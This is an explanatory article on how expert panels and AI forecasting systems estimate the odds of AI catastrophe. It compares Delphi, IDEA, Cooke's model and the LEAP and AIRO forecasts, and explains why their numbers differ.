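A gap between vulnerability and responsibility is normal. Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, so manufacturers and regulators have to. The researchers note that aviation has mandatory standards, liability and enforcement to make the responsible parties act, while comparable rules for AI are new or missing. They also argue that a developer who slows down to improve safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. This is a good economic argument, but the ratings don't prove it. The panel rated developers themselves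 as moderately to highly vulnerable, since they face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage.

### How much agreement counts as consensus

Delphi researchers have no standard definition of consensus. In their main text, the MIT and Queensland researchers define it as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. They applied this definition only to vulnerability and responsibility, because the severity answers were spreads of probability rather than single ratings.

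Suppose 20 experts rate how vulnerable hospitals are to a risk. One gives a rating of 2, two give 3, eleven give 4 and six give 5. The median is 4. Nineteen of the 20 ratings (95%) are within one point of the median, but only eleven (55%) equal it.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Main text: 90% within one point, over 60% on the median | No consensus |
| Supplement: 90% within one point, over 50% on the median | Consensus |
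| Charts: 90% within one point | Consensus |

The paper uses all three versions, so the consensus marks in its charts are best read as meaning that nearly everyone gave similar answers, which is weaker than the main text's definition.

The experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may come from the scale, because two experts who both answered 5, the highest rating, might have disagreed if they could have answered 6 or 7.

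What the experts disagree about also matters. The researchers argue that better evidence could settle most disputes over who is vulnerable, but that disputes over responsibility are largely about values. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that, with forecasts of advanced AI, it is more important for decision-makers to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values than to know whether they agree. On severity, the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, the number that has attracted the most attention.

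### The experts' top concerns

The researchers also showed all 24 risks to every expert and asked which three worried them most over the next five years. The answers were widely scattered. Only 26.8% of experts chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with about 12.5% for each risk if everyone had picked three at random. Power centralisation (23.5%) came second, followed by disinformation and influence (22.1%), then loss of consensus reality, or a shared sense of what is true (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

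Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency, was 8th on this list but 20th by average severity. One possible reason is that everyone answered the question about concerns, while only people who said they knew the subject rated its severity. The researchers also suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people. That seems likely here, because none of its ten areas covers psychological harm or dependence. A health ministry might reasonably give more weight to the list of concerns, while a civil defence agency would learn more from the probabilities of catastrophe.

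### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be combined

Even with mitigations, each of the 24 risks had at least a 5% probability of catastrophe. If each probability were exactly 5% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The assumption of independence behind this startling number is wrong. Some of the categories overlap, such as dangerous capabilities and weapons, and many of the risks share causes. Rapid AI progress, for example, could make cyberattacks, unemployment and loss of control more likely at the same time.

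Suppose there is a 10% chance of very rapid progress, in which case each risk has a 41% probability of catastrophe, and that otherwise each has a 1% probability. Each risk still has an overall probability of 5%:

(0.10 × 0.41) + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.05

But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only about 29%. At least one is almost certain if progress is rapid, and the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, if it isn't.

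The combined chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the risks always occur together, to 100%, if they overlap as little as possible. The researchers did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn readers not to conclude that a catastrophe is likely because 18 risks each reached 10%. But if the business-as-usual estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is right, the chance of at least one catastrophe under business as usual is at least that high.

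### Objections and the researchers' replies

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through a colleague's nomination, only 163 (20%) completed it, and others put themselves forward. The researchers accept that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own specialities. They also note that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and suggest weighting future samples to make them more representative. They defend letting people rate only the risks they knew about, on the grounds that telling 24 technical risks apart takes specialist knowledge. But the experts judged their own expertise for each risk, and Rowe and Wright report mixed evidence on whether such self-ratings identify the more accurate panellists.

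The definition of pragmatic mitigations is only one sentence long, so one expert may have imagined voluntary company policies and another an international treaty. This makes the benefits of mitigation hard to interpret. The researchers kept the definition short on purpose because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would give people a number to fix on without making the policies clearer. Six experts who tested the survey understood the phrase to mean realistic measures for the near future. A short list of example policies would have been a better compromise, since it would have made the definition more concrete without including a budget.

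The definitions of catastrophe also differ in severity. The researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that any scale covering so many kinds of harm involves such judgements, and that fixing the problem would take a separate Delphi study.

The financial threshold may matter even more. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after the test group called it too low, which left losses of, say, $50 billion without a category. One panellist thought that, even with mitigations, it would be hard to keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which over five years adds up to $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic without any single disaster. Another asked whether experts should count all the harm AI causes or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Experts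 who answered such questions differently were estimating different things. For example, a formula that underestimates some patients' kidney disease may keep them from getting transplants, but the alternative might be an expensive test that their insurance won't cover.

Nobody tested whether the panellists were good at forecasting. The researchers acknowledge that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a proven forecasting record do, but reply that their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a loose check, because risks of 1% and 10% could justify very different policies. Other panels have given far lower probabilities, partly because they set a higher threshold for catastrophe.

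These problems make the individual percentages unreliable. The ranking is somewhat more reliable, because a panel that overestimates every risk may still put them in a sensible order. But experts may find it easier to imagine a million deaths from a weapon than from a gradual social change, which would move security risks up the ranking.

### When experts do not agree

Some Delphi panels never reach agreement. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020 to find the most pressing ethical problems and the best responses to them. The rounds drew 41, 26 and 43 usable responses. The experts first named problems and solutions, then rated 52 possible measures, and finally chose up to three of the 15 highest-rated.

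The experts reached no clear consensus. The most popular measure, better methods for testing AI systems, received only 16 votes, and its supporters disagreed about who should develop them, with suggestions including "global experts", "Europe" and "industries". The top 15 were mostly broad measures, such as education campaigns and ethical codes, and included no legislation. Stahl and colleagues attribute these results to the vagueness of the term "AI" and the connections between the problems AI raises. For example, privacy rules can affect discrimination, and new laws may depend on technical standards.

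The design may also have contributed. Each round asked a different question, so the experts never had a chance to revise their ratings after seeing what others thought. Without that step, there is less reason to expect their views to converge.

The organisers of a policy Delphi try to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them, without expecting the panel to agree. They typically ask separately how desirable and how likely a policy is. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this approach with 29 European experts on AI policy in 2024. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, of whom 12 had also taken part in the first. The researchers let new people join and asked new questions in the second round to collect as many views as possible.

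The experts thought many of the policies they wanted were unlikely. For example, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 were desirable, but only 28% thought they were likely. The experts also wanted citizens to have more say in AI policy but doubted that this would happen. Of the experts, 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% considered that undesirable. Stahl and colleagues had found a similar gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, their experts rated the 52 measures 3.99 on average for desirability, 3.62 for feasibility and 3.21 for probability.

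The experts agreed more on what would keep the European Union's AI law useful as technology changes. In the second round, 84% said it was important for the authorities to have enough resources to enforce the law. They gave less weight to careful legal definitions and least to "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision. Eighty percent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one person from industry took part in that round.

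Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by adding the percentages of experts who chose two neighbouring answers. A total of at least 80% counted as high consensus, at least 70% as medium and at least 60% as low. By this rule, the 20 invented ratings of hospitals show high consensus, because 17 of them (85%) are 4 or 5. The rule can also make a panel look more decided than it is. When the researchers asked whether safety concerns would soon lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models, the result counted as high consensus because 41% of the experts said this was unlikely and another 41% chose the neutral answer.

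The difference between desirable and probable policies matters for the MIT and Queensland results, because the panel estimated the risks with and without mitigations but not the chance that governments and companies would adopt them. For dangerous capabilities, it put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% without mitigations and 12% with them. The overall probability is about 14% if the mitigations have an 80% chance of being adopted, and about 19% if they have a 30% chance.

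## Forecasting panels: eliciting and combining probabilities

The MIT and Queensland panel gave probabilities for broad headings such as "dangerous capabilities". A forecasting panel answers narrower questions, each about an event that somebody can later check. Regulators increasingly want such numbers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what they are.

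### What makes a question forecastable

A forecastable question needs a defined event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Without them, nobody could score a probability attached to a reasonable worry such as "AI could knock out the power grid."

The organisers first have to choose the size of the blackout, say a million homes without electricity for 24 hours. They also have to decide what counts as AI's involvement, because many hackers now use a chatbot for something. They might include only attacks in which an AI system carried out part of the break-in without a person directing it. Then they add the dates and name a judge:

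> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will there be a cyberattack that cuts electricity to at least one million homes in one country for at least 24 hours, and in which an AI system carries out at least one step of the break-in without human direction? The answer is "yes" if the country's energy regulator or cybersecurity agency publicly reports this by the end of 2031, and otherwise "no".

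Because the question is so precise, it excludes a blackout caused by faulty AI software at a power company, an attack that hits 900,000 homes, and an attack whose details the government keeps secret. Organisers can ask several related questions to cover more of the original worry.

Resolution rules can exclude events that seem to fit the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

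Even careful organisers write questions that people misread. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, dropped a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Another question asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the first version of the paper presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But suppose a panellist sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, in which case 70% of her colleagues would call it rapid, and expects 20% of them to call it rapid even if it isn't. Her best answer is then 25%:

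(0.10 × 0.70) + (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

The researchers corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

### The IDEA protocol

Once the question is clear, the organisers need a procedure for getting good answers. Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") for a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded in the early 2010s.

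Each expert first investigates the question alone and writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. For the blackout, an expert might write 0.5%, 10% and 2%. Starting with the limits encourages experts to consider evidence on both sides before making a best guess.

A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ. One might argue that AI systems can already carry out much of a break-in, while another replies that grid operators usually restore power within hours. Unlike in a classic Delphi study, the experts talk to each other directly. The discussion also reveals misreadings of the question, such as counting blackouts of any length. The facilitator does not push for agreement.

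Finally, the experts estimate again in private, and the organisers aggregate the new answers, often by taking a simple average.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a test of the IDEA protocol in 2018. They asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 future outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the predictions once the outcomes were known. The groups' combined answers were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, and discussion improved the answers further. These results support combining judgements after a discussion, but they do not show that IDEA is better than Delphi.

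### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives careful and reckless experts the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first. In his "classical model", set out in a 1991 book, they answer about ten "seed questions" from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For example, a panel on AI fraud might estimate the losses that the FBI will publish in its next annual report.

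For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 5% chance of being above the high value. The weights depend on two factors.

Calibration measures whether the true values fall where she said they would. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of them will fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. With N seed questions, the score is

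Calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here pᵢ are the four expected shares, sᵢ are the observed shares, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck alone.

Information measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a background range that covers everyone's answers. Without this measure, an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

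The organisers multiply the two scores and usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. In the invented example below, three experts answer ten seed questions and the cut-off is 0.05. Their misses are split evenly between values that were too high and values that were too low.

| Expert | True values outside her range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
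| Ana | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 85% |
| Beth | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Carla | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

Carla sounds the most precise but gets no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less, so the experts' weights depend mostly on calibration.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in 2017. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study when they used the same seed questions to set the weights and judge the result, but this is an easy test because the weights were chosen to fit those questions. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Its ranges were about half as wide in information terms as those from equal weighting, but somewhat less well calibrated. In an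 earlier, smaller test by Robert Clemen, performance weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

Evidence from AI forecasters is similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against professional forecasters, where 0 is a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. This suggests that including many weak forecasters can make a combined forecast less accurate, though it is not a test of Cooke's formula.

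Suitable seed questions are hard to find for AI catastrophes, because an expert who knows how uncertain to be about next year's fraud losses may not know how uncertain to be about human extinction.

### Ways to combine the answers

Suppose nine experts give an event a 1% chance and one gives it 90%. The mean is

(9 × 1% + 90%) / 10 = 9.9%

The median, or middle answer, is 1%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, starts by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 1% becomes odds of about 0.0101, and 90% becomes odds of 9. Multiplying the ten odds and taking the tenth root gives

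(0.0101⁹ × 9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0199

which converts back to a probability of about 2%. The second column shows what happens if three more experts move to 90%.

| Rule | Nine at 1%, one at 90% | Six at 1%, four at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.9% | 36.6% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 13% |

The mean makes sense if one expert is probably right but nobody knows which. It also keeps the probabilities adding up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues use it for questions with several possible outcomes. But one careless or mischievous answer can multiply the result, and the mean can be poorly calibrated even when every expert is well calibrated.

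People favor the median when they think an extreme answer is more likely to be a mistake than an insight. Murphy and colleagues note that it performs well in many settings. But it can conceal a large minority, as the second column shows, and it can change abruptly. If two more experts moved from 1% to 90%, so would the median.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who hold different pieces of evidence, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, also multiplies odds. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too. But a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, however high the other estimates are. The geometric mean also depends heavily on whether an expert answers 0.1% or 0.001%, a difference few people can judge.

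The choice between mean and median matters in real surveys. In 2023, Katja Grace's team asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Either would be an honest headline figure. When a survey will inform decisions about catastrophes, organisers should publish both figures and the spread of answers, because a government may want to prepare for a danger that only a minority of experts consider likely.

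### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest continuing effort to collect such forecasts from AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Its first three survey waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

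The panellists receive five or six questions about once a month. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, and the Institute adds prizes for accuracy, which it scores with the Brier score for probabilities and similar rules for quantities. If a question will have no reliable data to settle it, the panel may estimate the answer on the closing date. The Institute is also studying "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters predict what another skilled group will say. That would allow prizes for questions about extinction, but a panellist could win a prize by predicting other people's mistakes.

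Panellists also explain their answers in writing, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words. The researchers use these explanations to find out what people disagree about and to write new questions. For example, they asked experts to name AI's main cognitive limitations, then asked in the next wave which of these would still be serious in 2030. Human and AI judges award prizes for the best explanations. The Institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that panellists can't tailor their explanations to them.

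The panel may still attract people who are unusually worried about AI. In the first wave, 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on AI risk. Experts working at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results of the first three waves, but those waves did not ask about catastrophes, on which effective altruists may differ more from other experts.

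Surveying the same people again shows who has changed their mind. A survey of new participants could not separate changes in opinion from changes in the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

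### LEAP's 2026 risk forecasts

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths at today's population, far above the million-death threshold in the MIT and Queensland study.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts conditional on two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The unconditional figures come from the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

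| By | Slow progress | No scenario given | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

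These figures do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or a fiercer arms race, either of which would be dangerous in itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses elections as an example. If a party is more likely to win when the economy is bad, its victory will predict a bad economy even if the party does no harm.

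The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts whose estimates gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming involved in almost every route to catastrophe, while others thought that the main non-AI dangers remained substantial on their own.

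For a smaller disaster, the panel's probabilities were much higher. Experts gave a median chance of 62% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon came further behind.

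The two thresholds in that definition differ greatly in severity. One airliner crash could kill fifty people, whereas most hurricanes cause less than $100 billion in damage. We can therefore infer little from the 62% about the chance of a disaster on the scale of $100 billion.

Cybercrime is easier to forecast because the FBI already publishes annual losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Only about 4% of that came from complaints that mentioned AI, but the panel forecast the total:

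| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid-progress scenario, experts saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031. Many cited deepfakes and personalised scams, and those with high forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders. These forecasts will be useful for checking the panel's accuracy, but the Institute can score only the set for the scenario that occurs. If progress is moderate, it can score neither set.

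The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and experts expected that number to stay roughly the same. If AI progressed rapidly, however, they saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more authoritarian states cited AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression.

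### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI systems similar questions. In September 2026 it launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a public dashboard of forecasts by four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Institute chose the highest-scoring models on an index of general AI capabilities, taking at most one from each model family. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The system runs weekly, and its headline number is the unweighted median of the four answers.

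AIRO uses nearly the same threshold as LEAP: an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Its forecasts from 10 September 2026 were:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

For 2050, the AI systems' median forecast was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' 2% and slightly more than the 5% those experts gave for rapid progress. The four answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12% and the mean of all four is about 5.3%. The choice between median and mean matters less here than in the survey of AI researchers.

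AIRO also covers smaller disasters, including epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The models make conditional forecasts as well. Their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI capabilities would grow faster over the next six months, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. The models answer so many questions every week that a human panel would tire of the work.

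### Why skill on ordinary questions may not carry over

AI systems have become very good forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. ForecastBench, the Institute's benchmark, includes questions about economic data, share prices and conflicts, as well as questions from prediction markets. The comparison with superforecasters is imperfect because they last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, but the Metaculus contest also ended in a near tie between the best bots and professionals.

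These tests can hardly detect errors in very small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.05% and a model says 0.5%, ten times too high. On average, the mistake worsens its Brier score by

(0.005 − 0.0005)² ≈ 0.00002

Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, about 500 times as much as saying 0.5% when the true chance is 0.05%. A model could therefore top a benchmark while its estimates of rare events were wrong by a factor of ten. Checking those estimates would take something like a thousand comparable questions, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Events with a 0.5% chance would occur about five times in a thousand questions, and events with a 0.05% chance about once in two thousand.

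About a year ago, the Institute found that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists whom Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Questions about cause and effect are harder still, because nobody can replay history with one thing changed. The Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change a single decision and see what follows. Both people and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

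Four models may also provide much less evidence than four independent experts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that combining models helps when they are skilled and make different mistakes. But research on AI forecasters has mostly measured their accuracy and neglected how often they make the same errors, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). AIRO's launch models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models can also read the same websites, including the Institute's reports of what LEAP's experts think.

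Kauk put the question from Grace's survey to 241 language models without web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because they had learned from much of the same writing, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without published estimates would give the same answers.

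## Why panels give very different odds of an AI catastrophe

The MIT and Queensland panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5%. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at about 0.3%. The first estimate is roughly 70 times the second, even though the panels answered within a year of each other and the first estimate covers only one of 24 risks. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the organisers asked, so it doesn't show that the experts are guessing.

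| | MIT and Queensland | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or comparable harm to democracy, rights or privacy | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Assumption about policy | No new measures against AI risks | None |
| Form of the answer | 100 points divided among five levels of harm | A single probability |
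| Published figure | Mean | Median |
| Experts | People who work on AI risk | Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists |

### What counts as a catastrophe

LEAP's threshold is so high that an AI-caused war on the scale of the Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's people, would fall well short of it. The same war would exceed the MIT and Queensland panel's threshold for deaths dozens of times over. That panel would also count a total surveillance state as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. Experts who focused on financial loss would mainly have been estimating the chance that AI costs the world $100 billion.

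The odds depend heavily on how severe a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that by 2050 there was a 62% chance of a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance of one that killed a tenth of humanity.

Superforecasters, who have a reputation as sceptics about AI risk, gave the smaller disaster a slightly higher chance than the experts did. This suggests that the superforecasters' doubts are mainly about the most extreme outcomes.

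### A closer comparison

The smaller disaster allows a fairer comparison with the MIT and Queensland study, because both definitions include $100 billion in damage. Multiplying LEAP's 62% by the one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

This is between the MIT and Queensland panel's 21.5% without new mitigations and its 12% with them. The 70-fold gap has almost disappeared.

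The 16% is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of the disaster by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 90%. They put the chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens by 2050 at all, at 25%, 10% and 40%. The medians are again 62% and 25%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives a 7.5%, 6.2% and 36% chance of the disaster by 2031, so the median is 7.5% rather than 16%.

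The panels were also asked about different events. LEAP counts an accident that kills 50 people, while the MIT and Queensland threshold is one million deaths. LEAP's question covers every kind of AI-driven event, but the 21.5% from MIT and Queensland is for dangerous capabilities alone. Both differences should make LEAP's estimate higher, yet it is lower. But LEAP asked about a single event, whereas MIT and Queensland panellists could add up losses over five years or count the collapse of democracy. The close match is therefore partly luck, and LEAP's experts are probably still less worried.

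### How the form of the answer changes the number

The 21.5% is a mean, which a few very worried experts can pull up. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace's team, the mean was about three times the median. If the MIT and Queensland answers were equally skewed, their median would be about 7%.

Dividing points among five levels of harm may also have raised the number. An expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed options tend to favour equal shares. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because six of the 24 risks came out below 10%, but it is a reason to distrust the absolute numbers more than the differences between risks.

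The format can have a far larger effect when people judge very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique of LEAP, cites a survey that the Institute published in 2023. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

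It isn't clear how much of this came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples. People who think in whole percentages have no option between 0% and 1%, and reading an example about lightning gives them a reason to consider one in a million. Experts with settled views and forecasters who often work with small probabilities are probably less susceptible, but even a much weaker effect could matter for an estimate like 0.3%.

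Changing the response scale can help with some of these problems. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) had people answer probability questions by typing a number, clicking on a line from 0% to 100%, or clicking on a line with a magnifier. People who used either line gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. Answers from all three formats correlated with people's health behaviour and outcomes, and the line seemed slightly better where the formats differed. The study supports using a visual scale, but it does not show that people can tell 0.3% from 0.03%.

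### When small changes in wording matter

People who know very little about an event can give different answers to questions that sound almost the same. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. One side has a star, two do not, and nobody knows about the other three. A person might answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, because only one side is known to have a star. The same person might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star *could* come up, because as many as four sides might have one.

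CSET argues that AI risk is more like rolling a die with hidden sides than an ordinary die, and recommends reporting both ends of the range, called "belief" and "plausibility". The range shows how much of an estimate comes from ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show. But a range from 17% to 67% may not help a government choose between two policies, so it would still need to decide how much weight to give the hidden sides.

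Wording can mislead readers as well as panellists. The 23% for rapid AI progress in LEAP's first report was a forecast vote share, but until the Institute corrected the wording, a reader could have copied it into a risk assessment as a probability.

In a later LEAP question, panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the result as most experts expecting such AI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The question's wording makes clear that a panel vote decides the outcome, but a reader who sees only the summary may not realise this.

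### Who joins the panel

Specialists and generalists can disagree widely even when they answer identical questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined by the same threshold as in LEAP, the median superforecaster gave 0.01% and the median AI specialist gave 0.35%, 35 times as high. The groups discussed the threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

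One explanation is self-selection, which may also have affected the MIT and Queensland panel. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI risk specialists and to answer surveys about it. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who looked into loss of control, found the arguments weak and went into medical imaging would be less likely to appear in either sample.

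But expertise can also cause worry. People who study a danger and find it serious often go to work on it, so excluding everyone worried would remove some of the best-informed people. An association with effective altruism doesn't show whether somebody joined because of good arguments or because of friends.

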